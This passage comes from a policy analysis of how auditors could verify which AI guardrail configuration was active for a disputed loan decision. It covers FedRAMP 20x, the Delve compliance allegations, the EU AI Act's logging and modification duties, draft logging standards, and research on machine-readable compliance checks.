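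For each applicable rule, the company must explain in its Security Decision Record how it follows the rule, or why it does not and what risk results. It adds its own checks and those of an independent assessor. The record also needs a version number, the date and time of the last update, and the source of that update. All of this would be useful to an auditor of the lender. But the required details do not include a hash, so they alone would not reveal that someone had edited and backdated a record.

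The certification rules from FedRAMP (2026) require the JSON to be valid against templates that the programme describes as "lightweight and flexible". Validation checks only the file's form, so a file that lists an unencrypted bucket as encrypted passes if the entry is in the right field.

Assessors therefore still have to examine the service. FedRAMP tells them that documentation "cannot prove that a measure exists or works", and asks them to verify and validate the operating service. In verification, they check whether the company implemented what it documented. In validation, they check whether the implementation produces the intended results. For the lender's health filter, this would roughly mean checking the claims that the filter was in force and that it was effective. Neither check concerns a particular request, so assessors could complete both without establishing whether the filter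 ran on the disputed application.

### FedRAMP 20x in November 2026

In 20x, companies demonstrate their security mainly through measurements, which FedRAMP groups under Key Security Indicators. Some indicators are much easier to automate than others. One in FedRAMP's *Key Security Indicators* (2026) requires a company to review persistently whether its security training is effective. Software can count the employees who finished a course, but a person has to judge whether the course was effective.

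Under the 20x rules, a Class C company must include all its daily figures for up to the past year, where available, while a Class B company needs only summaries. The auditor who arrives in September could therefore look up the figure for 5 March in a Class C record. It might show that 99% of servers had the approved settings that day, without identifying the server that handled the application.

The daily figures might also have gaps. FedRAMP requires many activities to happen "persistently", which it defines as in repeated cycles that may be irregular and interrupted. It adds that federal policy has historically misused "continuous" to mean this. Auditors should probably suspect similar gaps when AI monitoring is described as continuous.

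FedRAMP opened 20x to all cloud companies over the summer of 2026. Will (2026), in *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full 'Class C' certification*, reported on 3 November that the AI search company Perplexity had become the first to earn a full Class C certificate. Seven services had full certificates in Class A, the entry level, and no service had one in Class B or D. Another 12 services had pilot certificates in Class B, and about 14, including OpenAI's ChatGPT, had them in Class C. Nearly 100 more had started the process. FedRAMP (2026) has marked pilot certificates separately in its marketplace since 21 October, so buyers can tell which companies have met the final rules.

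Several of these services are AI products, but the certificates cover the security of the cloud service and the government data in it. So Perplexity's certificate, for example, is not evidence that a content filter ran on any particular question.

These figures also count certificates, not wrong settings. FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026), which announced the opening of 20x, promises clearer and more reusable evidence but gives no figure for misconfigurations before and after automation. Such a figure would be hard to interpret, because a company that starts scanning every day will find more wrong settings than it did with a yearly review. Its recorded total could rise while its security improved. A fair test would apply the same outside scan to companies with and without automated checks, and allow for careful companies being more likely to automate. The case for policy-as-code rests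 mainly on how the method works, since software can check every bucket every day, which a person with screenshots cannot do.

### The allegations against Delve

Automated compliance also depends on the software actually collecting the evidence. Delve, a start-up founded in 2023, sells software that helps companies prepare for security audits such as SOC 2, in which an accounting firm reports on a company's security controls. In March 2026 an anonymous customer accused Delve of faking compliance for hundreds of clients (DeepDelver, *Delve*, 2026).

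According to DeepDelver, the platform offered ready-made minutes of board meetings that had never happened, three ready-made security incidents for a simulation exercise, and the same ten risks for every client's risk assessment. Most of the "integrations" that were supposed to read a client's systems were forms for uploading screenshots. A public page listed the client's security measures before the client had done any work, and more than half of those measures did not exist. DeepDelver also alleges that Delve wrote the auditors' conclusions in advance and that the audit firms simply signed them.

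Delve denies this. In its *Response to Misleading Claims*, Delve describes itself as an automation platform that does not issue compliance reports. It later added that it does not fake evidence, and that independent, licensed firms collect the evidence and issue the reports. Delve has also accused the anonymous writer of fabricating claims and choosing screenshots selectively, such as by highlighting one manual integration and ignoring more than 600 automated tests. Delve calls the ready-made documents standard templates, according to IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026).

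The accusations come from unnamed customers with a grievance, who say that leaked audit reports support their claims. *The Delve Scandal*, a blog post by the vendor Captain Compliance, repeats a claim that 493 of 494 leaked reports shared a template. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because honest reports from one platform might share a template too. Conclusions written before the client had supplied any evidence would be much harder to explain in an honest report.

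The two accounts also overlap more than their tone suggests, since a platform could run 600 automated tests and still leave many other items to forms and screenshots. A reader of the final report would need to know which statements came from a test and which from a form that someone had accepted with a click. DeepDelver admits that the writer's own company knowingly adopted inaccurate policies because it had no time to rewrite them. Those policies could mislead a customer even if Delve fabricated nothing.

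FedRAMP's rules address parts of this problem. Cloud companies remain responsible for the accuracy of everything in their package, including what an outside tool supplies, and 20x companies must check that their automation is accurate and sufficient. An auditor of AI guardrails could ask for the same, and should also ask that each item in a compliance report state whether software read it from the running system or a person entered it.

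### Which of these conditions AI guardrails share

Many of these tools would work on AI guardrails. Software can read a Bedrock or Foundry guardrail's settings through an API, much as it reads a storage bucket's. If each of the lender's servers had reported which configuration version it had loaded, a few lines of Rego could have flagged any server still on version 12 on the morning of 5 March. For this kind of check, AI companies mostly need to repeat what cloud engineers have already done.

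The meaning of an encryption setting stays the same over time, which is an advantage over filters whose classifiers a supplier can retrain. AES-256, a standard encryption method, works the same way from one month to the next, and anyone can test a program's implementation of it against published examples.

Classifiers also complicate the idea of deterministic telemetry. If the lender's filter gave the application a score of 0.83 for health information, a log of that score records how the system behaved, so it could qualify as deterministic telemetry. FedRAMP's definition excludes inferences like the classifier's judgment that the application contained health information. After retraining, the classifier might also give the same application a different score.

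A bucket's encryption setting also covers every new file in the bucket, whichever program wrote it. A request to an AI model, however, can bypass a guardrail or, in Foundry, name a different one. A scan of settings is therefore fairly strong evidence that a new file in a bucket is encrypted, but weaker evidence that the intended guardrail checked a particular loan application.

It also matters who reports the settings. The lender chooses the settings for its storage buckets, but the cloud company runs the storage and reports them, so the lender cannot easily falsify the report. The same is true of the filters the lender rents. A company that runs NeMo Guardrails on its own servers both chooses and reports its settings. Cloud companies in FedRAMP also describe their own services, which is why they need an outside assessor.

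FedRAMP also started with advantages that AI auditors lack. NIST had already published a catalogue of controls, and cloud companies wanted government customers enough to accept conditions. They risk losing their certificates if they ignore the rules, and FedRAMP's *20x Class A Related Rules* (2026) require them to report within five business days if they refuse an agency access to their evidence. Even so, FedRAMP received no Rev5 submissions in its preferred format in 2025. A small required file, with the version, the date and the source of each value, seems a more realistic first demand on AI companies than a complete common language.

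Whoever writes that demand should be careful about setting minimum values. FedRAMP found that when it required an action at least every 30 days, companies made 30 days their goal, even when their commercial service might already have done it daily. Almost none tried to exceed the minimum, and FedRAMP has removed most of its fixed values from Rev5. If a regulator set a minimum strength for content filters, many companies would probably choose exactly that strength.

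## What the EU AI Act requires to be logged, kept and shown

European Union law already imposes record-keeping duties for AI, but it does not require a short file with a version, a date and a source for each value. *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), known as the AI Act, applies most of these duties to high-risk AI systems, meaning those in certain sensitive uses or regulated products. Providers, who develop a system and market it or put it into service under their own name, have more duties than deployers, who use it under their own authority. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed the high-risk duties and rewrote some of them.

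No article in either text expressly requires a company to record which guardrail configuration was active at a given time. A regulator could argue that some articles imply such a requirement, and the strength of that argument depends largely on what "substantial modification" means.

### When the duties start, and whether they reach the lender

The high-risk duties were due to begin in August 2026, but the technical standards that companies need were not ready. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices. Annex III includes systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness, so the earlier date applies to the lender.

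The lender is probably both provider and deployer because, although it bought its language model from a developer, it built the loan system itself and put it into service for its own use. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from the think tank CERRE, gives a similar example in which a company licenses a general-purpose AI system, builds a tool on it that ranks job applicants, and so becomes the provider of a high-risk system.

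The lender could still fall outside the high-risk duties if its system is already in service when they begin. Under the amended Article 111, such a system comes under the duties only if its design later changes significantly. (Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.) A lender that launched in 2026 and never changed the design could run the system for years without any duty under the Act to keep logs. The Act does not define a significant change in design. If adding a health filter counts as one, a lender that improves its protections this way takes on all the high-risk duties, which it could have avoided by leaving the system unchanged.

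Suppose, then, that the lender launched its system in January 2028 and refused the disputed loan on 5 March of that year.

### What Article 12 covers

Under the logging rule on the European Commission's *Article 12* page, a high-risk system must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout its lifetime. Its logging must be able to capture events relevant to three purposes: identifying situations in which the system may present a risk or undergo a substantial modification, supporting the provider's monitoring after launch, and helping the deployer monitor the system in use.

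For most systems, Article 12 specifies only these purposes and leaves the contents of the log open. It sets minimum contents for one use, remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watch list. Those logs must include:

- the start and end of each use
- the reference database that the system searched
- the input that led to a match
- the people who verified the result.

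The database is the item on this list closest to a setting. The list omits the match threshold, which determines how similar two faces must be before the system reports a match.

Some compliance guides include "system configuration" among the items that Article 12 requires. The word "configuration" does not appear in the article.

A regulator could still argue that the duty is implied. If logs must help to identify a substantial modification, they presumably have to record changes to the settings, because nobody can assess an unrecorded change. The article also requires a level of traceability appropriate to the system's purpose. For a system that affects whether people get loans, this could reasonably include recording which rules were in force for each loan application.

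The lender could reasonably reply that the legislators listed specific fields for biometric systems but chose not to for credit. It could add that Article 12 concerns events, and a configuration that stays the same for two months produces none. The lender could satisfy a duty to log changes with the single entry "3 March, version 13 released". A server that missed the update and kept running version 12 might have no event to log, because nothing on it changed. An auditor would need each server to report its version regularly or with every request, and Article 12 does not clearly require either.

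### When a changed filter is a substantial modification

*Article 12* on artificialintelligenceact.eu defines a substantial modification as a change after launch that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that a system meets the Act's requirements. The change must also either affect the system's compliance with those requirements or modify the purpose for which the provider assessed the system. The requirements include risk management, data quality, human oversight, accuracy and robustness.

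CERRE treats changes to safeguards as one of four kinds of change that could affect compliance. Its examples include reconfigured input or output filters, replaced guardrails and new safety thresholds. In a related example, a retailer's personnel department lowers the cut-off score for shortlisting job applicants through the vendor's settings page. The risks may have shifted even though nobody has changed any code or training data. CERRE leaves open whether this change is substantial and asks for official guidance on such cases.

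The definition is easier to apply to some changes to the lender's health filter than to others. The filter removes any passage that scores above its threshold. The figures below are invented.

| Change | Is it a substantial modification? |
|---|---|
| The lender lowers the threshold from 0.80 to 0.75, and its initial assessment allowed for anything from 0.70 to 0.85 | No, because the lender planned for it |
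| The lender raises the threshold to 0.95, outside that range | Probably, if the filter then misses enough health information to weaken a protection that the lender's risk assessment relied on |
| The lender switches the filter off for a day to repair a fault | Possibly, since the definition sets no minimum duration |
| The cloud company retrains the classifier, and the threshold stays at 0.80 | Unclear. It depends on how much the filter's behaviour changes and whether the initial assessment allowed for supplier updates |
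| The lender adds the filter in the first place, as version 13 did | Unclear, because the definition covers changes that "affect" compliance and does not say whether they must make it worse |

The last case matters most for the disputed loan. Version 13 may have removed the applicant's explanation for a gap in earnings but left the gap itself, even though the change looks like a pure improvement. Without the explanation, the model's assessment of people who have been ill could be less accurate. On that view, version 13 affected compliance with the accuracy requirement, and the lender should have reassessed the system before using it.

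The Blue Guide, the EU's general guidance on product safety, points to a narrower test. CERRE reduces it to a rule of thumb: a change is substantial if it goes beyond the risks the maker first assessed, introduces a new danger or makes an existing one worse, and calls for extra protection. A regulator applying this test would probably not object to a stricter filter unless someone showed that it did harm.

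The word "planned" also gives providers a lot of control because, as CERRE observes, they can choose how broadly to define the scope of their initial assessment. If the lender had declared a range from 0.10 to 0.99, almost no change of threshold would have been a substantial modification. Providers of credit systems carry out the conformity assessment themselves, so nobody else would necessarily have questioned the range before launch. An auditor should ask how the lender justified the range and whether it tested the filter at both ends.

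A series of minor updates could also add up to a substantial modification, and CERRE suggests that the AI Office, the European Commission's body for supervising AI, could require a periodic review to check for this. The review would need a complete record of the updates, so companies would have a practical reason to log every change to a filter. CERRE raises the review only as an option, and argues that routine updates should normally stay outside the rules. Companies that supported or contributed to its series include Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which have an interest in keeping routine updates outside the rules, though CERRE states that the views are the author's own. In June 2026 the AI Office was still preparing its guidelines on substantial modification.

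### Technical documentation, monitoring and incident reports

An auditor would probably learn more about the lender's guardrails from its technical documentation than from the logs Article 12 requires. Article 11 requires the provider to write this documentation before launch and keep it up to date. Annex IV lists the contents, which include the system's version and its relation to earlier versions, the versions of relevant software, and an explanation of how the components fit together. The provider must also include dated and signed test reports, and describe any changes it planned in advance and the "relevant changes" it has made over the system's lifetime.

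The description of relevant changes is the nearest thing in the Act to a configuration history. If the lender considers its health filter relevant, the documentation should mention version 13. But the lender can describe the change in a sentence, without including the file or a hash. The description covers only changes the provider makes, so it would not clearly include a classifier that the cloud company retrained. The provider must keep the documentation for ten years, but the Act does not specify whether this includes every superseded edition. A lender that overwrites its documentation with each update could present an accurate description of version 19 in September but little about its configuration in March.

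The amended Article 11 lets small and medium-sized enterprises, and now also somewhat larger firms called small mid-caps, provide less detail by using a simplified form that the Commission will write.

Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on how the system performs after launch, following a written monitoring plan. The Commission was originally required to impose a binding template for these plans. The amendment instead requires it to publish guidance by 2 September 2027, with a template that the recitals call voluntary. Adding a field for the active configuration version would take little effort, and many providers would probably fill it in because the template included it.

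Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents, which include deaths, serious harm to health and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. They must generally report an incident within 15 days of learning about it, and sooner in the gravest cases. They must also inform the authorities before investigating in any way that alters the system and might affect a later evaluation of the causes. If the lender had reported the refused loan as a possible case of discrimination, it could not have started its investigation by replacing version 13 without first telling the authorities. But the duty to report depends on a link, or a reasonably likely one, between the system and the breach, which the applicant cannot easily show without the records.

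### How long the logs last

Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers to keep a high-risk system's automatically generated logs for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. The 90-day period in the example card from *Policy Cards* would therefore normally be too short for a high-risk system. But even the six-month minimum would let the lender delete the logs of 5 March on 5 September 2028, possibly before the auditor arrived. An auditor could argue that six months is not "appropriate" for loans that people repay over years, but the Act sets no specific period for credit. If the lender is a bank, it must keep the logs as part of its records under financial services law, which may set a longer period.

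The duty also covers only logs under the company's control. The cloud company holds the filter's logs, and it is neither the provider nor the deployer of the loan system. Article 25 requires the lender and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the lender needs to comply, and the amendment allows fines for breaching this requirement. The lender should use this agreement to obtain the filter's logs. Article 25 does not require an agreement for tools that their makers publish under a free and open-source licence. A lender that ran NeMo Guardrails on its own servers would need no agreement with NVIDIA and would hold the logs itself.

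The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), by contrast, lets a company keep personal data only as long as it needs them for a stated purpose, and it gives health data extra protection. To show an auditor that the filter removed the reference to cancer treatment, the lender would have to keep the original text. That text is the most persuasive evidence, but it is also the hardest to justify keeping because it contains the information that the filter was supposed to keep out of the decision.

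The AI Act does not settle this conflict. Its six-month minimum applies unless other law, "in particular" data protection law, provides otherwise, and the GDPR sets no fixed retention periods. The EU's amendment added Article 4a, which permits some use of sensitive data to detect and correct bias but does not authorise an archive for future auditors. The company must delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.

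The lender can avoid much of the conflict by storing the configuration history separately from the applications. A record that a server loaded version 13 at 09:14 on 3 March contains nothing about any applicant, so the lender could keep it for ten years. A record that links the version to one application is personal data, but reveals much less than the application's text. Article 18 of the GDPR also lets applicants require the lender to keep data that it no longer needs if they need the data for a legal claim, but they would have to know this and act before the lender deleted the data.

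### Who can demand the records

If the lender is a regulated financial institution, its financial supervisor enforces the Act. Under Article 21, the supervisor can make a reasoned request for all the documents needed to show that the system complies, and for the automatically generated logs under the provider's control. Article 74 also gives the supervisor full access, including remotely, to the documentation and the data used to train and test the system, where its task requires it.

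Source code has stronger protection. Under *Article 74*, authorities can see it only if they need it to assess whether the system meets the requirements, and only after tests and checks based on the provider's data and documentation "have been exhausted or proved insufficient". The Act does not specify whether a safety configuration is documentation or source code. The lender's `config.yml` is mostly a list of settings, so the supervisor would have a good case for treating it as documentation. A rule written in Rego is harder to classify, because it is both a statement of policy and a small program. A company might call all of these files source code to delay an inspection.

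The AI Office has broader powers over a different group of systems. It alone supervises most AI systems whose provider, or another company in the same group, also developed the underlying general-purpose model, as OpenAI did for ChatGPT. It also supervises AI that is part of very large online platforms and search engines. The AI Office can enter business premises, copy records, order a company to explain its system and appoint independent auditors. It can also order a company to retain any data and documents the Office considers necessary, though this would not help if the company had already deleted its logs or never made them. The AI Office does not have these powers over the lender, which bought its model from an unrelated developer.

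National bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, must request records through the authority that supervises the system. The amended Article 77 entitles them to the records they need in a "machine-readable format", but only if the information was created or maintained under the Act. If the lender's documentation only describes the filter in a paragraph, the equality body gets that paragraph in a machine-readable format rather than the filter's settings.

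The applicant can complain to the supervisor and ask the lender to explain the AI system's role in the decision, but neither right includes access to the logs. These articles also give private auditors no general right of access, so an auditor normally needs the company's consent.

Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)* lists maximum fines of €7.5 million or 1% of worldwide turnover for giving authorities misleading information, and €15 million or 3% for breaching most other duties. A lender that backdated a configuration could face both fines, but only if someone could show that the file was false.

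### Two unfinished logging standards

Technical standards could supply the detail that Article 12 lacks. Companies do not have to follow them, but a company that follows a standard listed in the EU's Official Journal is presumed to meet the requirements that standard covers. Two standards on logging are in preparation. The international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, describes how AI systems should log events in general. The European standard, prEN 18229-1, builds on it and connects it to the Act. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported on 5 June that the international standard had reached its final draft and the European one had gone out for comment.

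CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the May draft of the European standard, has a clause of less than a page called "Events indicating potential substantial modifications". This is the most promising place for a rule that companies must log changes to their guardrails. The draft also has clauses on storage and retention, on protecting logs, and on continually reassessing which events to log.

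ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), an earlier draft of the international standard, groups the triggers for logging into operation, automated monitoring and human oversight. Its headings include software errors, unusual inputs, possible attacks, unwanted bias and model drift, but none mentions configuration changes, though these might fit under human oversight. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by the German electrical engineering association, lists the information to log as error details, how errors were handled, times, component identifiers and, where privacy permits, user identities. A component identifier could include a version number, but the draft doesn't specify a log format.

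The introduction to ISO/IEC 24970 warns that developers cannot fully know what is important to log until a system is running, which is a fair reason not to fix every field in advance. However, the active configuration version is easy to identify before launch, takes up very little space, and cannot always be reconstructed afterwards. A catalogue entry for the standard's European edition gives a publication date of 14 June 2027. If that date holds, companies will have less than six months to adapt their logs before the first high-risk duties apply.

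### Deployments outside the high-risk duties

Most everyday uses of AI fall outside these rules. The law firm Arthur Cox lists the Annex III areas as biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. A shop's customer service chatbot or a programmer's coding assistant would normally fall outside all of them. Grok's replies about South Africa and Copilot Chat's handling of confidential email probably did too, so Article 12 would not have required logs in either case, though configuration records would have been valuable in both.

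A system in a listed area can also be exempt from the duties if it poses no significant risk, for example because it only does preparatory work for a human decision. Its provider must still document that judgment and register the system. Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026) warns that this exemption may be narrower than many providers expect. The lender would be very unlikely to qualify, because a system that profiles individuals in a listed area is always high-risk.

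General-purpose assistants are harder to classify, since a personnel officer might use one to compare job applicants even if no one planned that use. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) address this partly through how a provider presents its product. *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, by datalawgy, explains that a provider cannot rely on terms of service that exclude high-risk uses if its marketing promotes them.

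The amendment's most direct reference to guardrails concerns a ban that applies whether or not a system is high-risk. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban also covers systems not built for this purpose if such output is reasonably foreseeable and reproducible, and if the provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. The recitals give "runtime prompt guardrails" and content filters as examples of safeguards, which should "demonstrably" prevent or sufficiently reduce such output. A provider accused of breaking the ban would want to show which filters were running at the time and how well they worked. But the ban does not require logging, so this evidence would exist only if the provider had chosen to keep it.

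Developers of general-purpose models have separate duties, and a voluntary code of practice describes how they can meet them. Its safety chapter covers the most capable models, which the Act classes as posing systemic risk. Developers that sign it commit to putting safety mitigations in place, which can include filters on a model's inputs and outputs, and to describing them in a report to the AI Office. They must also assign responsibility for managing risks. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) identifies four responsibilities: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and risk assurance. These commitments could help an auditor find out what protections a developer built around its model, but not what the lender added or which version the lender was running in March.

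### What the supervisor could obtain from the lender

In August 2028, before the six months end, the supervisor can demand some evidence on each of the four claims about the health filter.

| Claim | What the Act requires the lender to have | What might still be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Declared | Technical documentation that describes the system and relevant changes to it | The version 13 file itself, and a hash that an outsider held in March |
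| In force | Arguably, a log entry for the change on 3 March | The version that the server had loaded on 5 March |
| Executed | The logs that the system generated automatically, if the lender controls them | The filter's result for this application, if nobody recorded it or only the cloud company has it |
| Effective | Signed and dated test reports | The text before and after filtering, and tests of version 13 in particular |

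The supervisor could argue that a log without the configuration version falls short of the traceability that Article 12 requires, and try to fine the lender. Even if it won, the applicant would still not know whether the filter had run. The lender could prevent this before launch by stating in its technical documentation that the system records the configuration version with every decision. The supervisor could then check the logs against the lender's own description, without settling what Article 12 implies.

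## Writing AI rules as checks a computer can run

The supervisor can check the lender's logs against its technical documentation only if the documentation makes claims that a test could disprove. "The filter removes at least 95% of health references in our test applications" is such a claim, whereas "the filter removes health information effectively" is too vague to test. Several research groups have tried to write AI Act duties in similarly specific terms, so that software can test a system and store the result. Choosing what to test is much of the difficulty, because the Act uses words such as "appropriate" where the software needs a number.

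### How a duty becomes a check

Article 15 requires a high-risk system to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy. Suppose the lender decides that this duty covers its health filter. It then has to choose a measure, a set of test applications, a threshold and a consequence for failure. In simplified form, it might write:

```yaml
control-id: health-filter
metric_key: share_of_health_references_removed
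operator: ">="
threshold: 0.95
threshold_justification: "Pilot test, January 2028"
lifecycle_phase: validation
enforcement_mode: block
```

Each choice narrows the duty. The measure counts the references the filter misses but not the useful text it removes by mistake, so a filter that deleted every application would score 100%. If the test applications mention "cancer" but never "chemo", the score will not show whether the filter catches "chemo". A threshold of 0.95 also lets one health reference in twenty reach the model. The lender may have good reasons for these choices, but Article 15 does not provide them.

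### Sixteen additions to OSCAL

Most of the field names in this example come from *Making AI Compliance Evidence Machine-Readable* (Cilla Ugarte, Patricio Guisado and colleagues, 2026). The paper extends OSCAL, the NIST format for security assessments, to AI by adding 16 properties that a company can attach to a check.

| Purpose | Properties |
|---|---|
| Define the test | `metric_key`, `operator`, `threshold`, `target_type`, `evaluation_method` |
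| Set when it runs and what a failure does | `lifecycle_phase`, `evaluation_window`, `enforcement_mode`, `severity` |
| Link it to the company's risk management | `risk_id`, `treatment_id`, `policy_id`, `objective_id` |
| Justify the threshold | `threshold_justification`, `risk_acceptance_criteria`, `stakeholder_consultation_ref` |

The software has three layers. The policy layer is the file of checks, which the company stores and versions with the model's code. The evidence layer runs during training and records, among other things, the software versions, the hardware, and hashes of the data and the finished model. The enforcement layer calculates each metric, compares it with the threshold and writes the result as an OSCAL file. Depending on `enforcement_mode`, a failed check produces a log entry, an alert or a halt.

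Other OSCAL tools ignore properties they do not recognise, so the additions do not break them. But those tools would also accept a file with an absurd threshold, as would the official NIST template that the researchers used to validate their results.

They chose OSCAL partly because they believe FedRAMP requires it for all cloud authorisations. But FedRAMP says it received no Rev5 submissions in OSCAL in 2025 and has since made the format optional. Their other reasons still hold: OSCAL has existing software, and one file can link a check to several legal frameworks.

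### The credit-scoring test

The researchers tried their system on the German Credit dataset, a public set of 1,000 loans, and trained a simple statistical model to predict who would repay. They ran three checks on the data before training and two on the model afterwards.

| Check | Result | Required | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class imbalance in the data | 0.429 | Above 0.20 | Pass |
| Gender disparity in the data | 0.818 | Above 0.80 | Pass |
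| Age disparity in the data | 0.286 | Above 0.50 | Fail |
| Accuracy of the model | 0.795 | At least 0.70 | Pass |
| Gender difference in the model's predictions | 0.012 | Below 0.10 | Pass |

The disparity checks divide one group's rate of an outcome by another's, so 1 means the two rates are equal. The last check subtracts the rates, so 0 means they are equal.

When the age check failed, the software recorded the value 0.286 as an observation and the check as "not satisfied". It then created a risk entry with the metric, the value, the threshold and the comparison. It also added an open item to the plan of action (OSCAL's list of weaknesses to repair) and linked it to the risk. An auditor who found the open item could trace it back to the measurement.

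In blocking mode, the failure would have halted training. In the test, training went ahead, and the researchers reweighted the data to reduce the gender difference. They gave each record the weight

w = P(g) × P(y) / P(g, y)

where g is the borrower's gender and y is whether the borrower repaid. This increases the weight of combinations that are rarer than they would be if gender and repayment were unrelated. Women who repaid count about 1.08 times each, and women who defaulted about 0.85 times. The reweighting did not address age, so the repair item stayed open, and the researchers leave it for a later round before the system goes on the market.

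The record is useful because it preserves a failure that a written report might have left out. It is less informative about why the required value was 0.50. Venturalitica's *Level 1*, a tutorial from the company that maintains the software, attributes the age threshold to a compliance officer and warns engineers not to lower it just to pass. But the tutorial's policy file contains no justification for 0.50 and no link to a risk or treatment, although the new properties exist to record this information.

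### What the five numbers measure

Some of these checks, most clearly the gender check, measure something different from what their descriptions suggest. Besides the 0.818 in the table, Cilla Ugarte and colleagues report a ratio of 0.787, which would fail. They calculate it from "positive rates" of 35.16% for women and 27.68% for men. These match the default rates in *The Fairness of Credit Scoring Models* (2022), which reports that 109 of the 310 women in the dataset and 191 of the 690 men defaulted. "Positive" here therefore means that the borrower defaulted.

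The 0.818 seems to come from a different comparison, between divorced or separated men and single men. The tutorial takes gender from a column that combines sex with marital status. In the public dataset, 30 of the 50 borrowers labelled as divorced or separated men repaid, compared with 402 of the 548 labelled as single men. Dividing the first rate by the second gives 0.818.

| Comparison | Rates | Ratio | Against 0.80 |
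|---|---|---|---|
| Defaults, men and women | 27.7% and 35.2% | 0.787 | Fail |
| Repayments, women and men | 64.8% and 72.3% | 0.897 | Pass |
| Repayments, divorced or separated men and single men | 60.0% and 73.4% | 0.818 | Pass |

The published passing result for gender therefore probably compares two groups of men. The labels are also unreliable. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) reports that coding errors in the dataset have affected many studies that extract sex from this column. Everyone in the dataset had received a loan, so all three ratios measure repayment rather than loan approval.

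The age check has a similar problem. Venturalitica's *Full Lifecycle*, a longer walkthrough of the same test, enters each borrower's age in years rather than in age bands. Unless the software groups the ages internally, a few borrowers of the same age could have caused the failure.

According to the walkthrough, the imbalance check requires the smaller class, here the bad loans, to make up at least 20% of the data. Bad loans make up 30%, but the reported value is 0.429, the ratio of 300 bad loans to 700 good ones. A dataset with 170 bad loans in 1,000 would therefore pass, because 170/830 is 0.205, even though 17% is below the stated minimum.

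The accuracy threshold is also easy to meet. Because 700 of the 1,000 borrowers repaid, a model that predicted repayment for everyone would be right 70% of the time on the full dataset, which is enough to pass. It would also pass the final gender check, since it would treat women and men identically.

An auditor who saw only the thresholds and the passing results would miss all of this. The auditor also needs the definition of each metric and of the columns it uses. Outsiders can find such errors here because the software and the data are public, but a lender's customer records would not be public.

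### The medical imaging test and the study's limits

The second test used a ready-made model that outlines 105 anatomical structures in CT scans, as a hospital might when it adopts another developer's model. The checks covered sensitivity, specificity and the Dice coefficient, which measures how much the model's outline overlaps a reference outline. The software calculated results by age and gender and recorded them in 37 rows, each linked to its check. This shows that the software can record results for a very different kind of model, but the researchers report none of the scores, so readers can't tell how well the model performed.

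They also classify this system under Annex III of the AI Act, but the Act covers medical devices mainly through product safety law. Under the new start dates, that mistake could set a company's deadline eight months too early, and software that reads the file would not correct it.

Both tests produce evidence before a system goes on the market. The researchers suggest that a monitoring program could later read the same file and apply it to live traffic, but describe that program as hypothetical. For the disputed loan, their method could show how the lender's filter performed in January 2028, but not what it did on 5 March. They did not test language models. They set the thresholds themselves, and one of them founded Venturalitica, which the paper declares as an interest.

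### Linking the evidence for one decision

*Ontological Knowledge Blocks* (Sharma and Kunkel, 2026) focuses on individual decisions instead of training runs. It uses an ontology, a formal description of the kinds of things in a domain and how they relate. For each decision, an AI service produces a small network of records that links the decision to its log, its explanation and the activity that produced it, and links that activity to the model it used. People write and approve each legal duty as a structured record, which software then converts into a rule that tests whether the required links and values exist.

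This suits the lender's problem better than a list of metrics. A rule could require every refused loan to link to a configuration version and a health filter result. If an application from a broker's website had bypassed the filter, the missing link would count as a violation. An OSCAL file could also store such a result, but the ontology makes it easier to query how the records for one loan are linked.

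The prototype allocates computing time on a supercomputer. In 24 runs with handcrafted cases, every rule gave the expected result. With the service unchanged, a decision without an explanation passed the US and Chinese rules but failed the EU rules. The median check took about 14 to 62 milliseconds, depending on the rules.

A weakness that matters more for an audit is that the service being tested supplies the fairness rule's limit along with the evidence. The rule divides the difference between two groups' allocations by the larger allocation. With a limit of 0.20, allocations of 120 and 110 hours pass with a result of 0.083, while allocations of 200 and 50 hours fail with 0.75. If the service supplied a limit of 0.80 instead, the second allocation would pass. An auditor should therefore insist that the limit come from an approved policy file rather than from the service.

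Rules can also fail silently. If a rule applies to records labelled "Decision" but the service labels them "LoanDecision", the rule matches no records and the check reports no violations. Sharma and Kunkel propose an automatic test for such mismatches as future work. Until one exists, an auditor should ask for the number of records checked against each rule, as well as the number of violations.

### How far companies have tried such tools

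*Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) reviews 44 studies of tools that build responsible AI practices into the development and running of AI systems. Many of the studies propose designs or prototypes, but few test them over long periods in production. The two screeners often disagreed about which studies qualified (their agreement score at the full-text stage was 0.28, where 1 is perfect), so the exact number of studies means little. The shortage of long-term tests is probably a safer conclusion, since it recurs across different kinds of tool.

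One of the reviewed studies examined 85 open-source projects that used libraries for fairness, privacy or explanation. Their developers mostly logged technical data, such as training performance, and rarely fairness measures. Even developers who had the tools often kept no evidence for an auditor. Commercial projects may differ, but the reviewers found similar obstacles elsewhere, including extra work, unclear responsibility and alerts that nobody knew how to act on.

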